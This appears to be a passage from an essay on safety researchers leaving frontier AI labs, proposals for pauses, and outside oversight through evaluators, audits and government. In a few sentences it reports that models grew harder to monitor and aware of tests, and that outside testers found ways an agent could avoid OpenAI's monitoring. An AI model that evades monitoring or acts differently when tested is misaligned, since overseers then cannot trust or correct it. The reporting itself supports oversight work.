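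Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for a global pause to fail. He thinks, but is not sure, that a moderate number of resignations could help even then by raising awareness. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that every side in a race can believe that it is the good one and has to stay ahead. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as answering that he wants the most safety-minded companies to agree on a pause among themselves if governments fail to arrange a wider one.

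A company can also stop research on making its models more capable without its staff leaving. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a lab do this, move the researchers to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals do not follow. Safety staff would have to stay for this to work, and some of the reassigned researchers would probably join them.

Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone should build superintelligence, a separate question from whether one model needs another month of tests. An employee who wants the extra month usually has a better chance of getting it by staying. If they think the company should not train such models at all, better tests will not resolve their objection, and Bengio's argument is much stronger.

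### Where leavers go

Many safety staff move to another frontier lab. Leike, Schulman and Andrea Vallone went from OpenAI to Anthropic. These moves can make the new employer's models safer, but they do not slow the race between labs, and may speed it up if the safety work helps the new employer launch sooner. Others join or found start-ups. Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

Benton was about to join METR, which tests frontier models and investigates incidents. Benton thinks there will not be enough political support for slowing AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening, and wants to show that independent checks are possible. An evaluator who has worked inside a lab knows which records exist and what to ask for, even if confidentiality bars them from revealing the contents. Including Benton, at least ten people from safety teams or involved in public warnings left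 OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 without being dismissed, three of them from Anthropic.

People also move from outside evaluators to labs. According to Korbak and colleagues, Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, and Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research. These moves spread expertise, but an evaluator who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to criticise it gently.

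OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 illustrates the kind of knowledge a lab can lose when staff leave. Tomek Korbak had co-written the company's safety strategy and was helping to find out why its newest models had become harder to monitor. Balesni was among the first to notice that models were becoming aware of tests. Reports can preserve the results of such work, but the researchers also remember which explanations failed and which odd results nobody had time to follow up. Korbak's contacts at METR may also have trusted him, and a successor would have to earn that trust. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge how well it has replaced the three.

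### Who outside a lab can affect a release?

On September 12, 2026, Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. After their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use the dismissal as a reason to limit METR's access or stop working with METR.

OpenAI has since let METR publish uncomfortable findings. In October, METR reported on a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, ran the test with deep access. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI later said it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It may have planned this change anyway, but it addressed a gap the outsiders had reported.

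This doesn't show that OpenAI has kept its promise. METR's report covered the monitoring system as it stood on July 21, before Altman made the promise, and three weeks of access is not ongoing access. As of early December, no clear public evidence showed whether OpenAI had kept the promise or abandoned it. OpenAI could settle this by announcing which evaluators have access, what they can see, and whether they may publish their findings without its approval. Even with full access, evaluators could warn OpenAI about a launch but not block it, because Altman did not promise them a veto.

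An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require them. An auditor may be able to prove that a lab broke its own rules, which safety staff often cannot do in public. But a lab can launch several models between audits, so an auditor will often learn about a rushed launch only afterwards.

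The US government is the only outsider known to have taken frontier models off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had set up a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out a licensing requirement. A Lawfare analysis in October still called the result a licensing system in practice.

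The government can therefore hold a model back, which safety staff usually can't, but nobody outside it knows what standard it applies. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to federal authorities, so an employee's warning could reach officials who can hold a model back. There is no public record of this happening.
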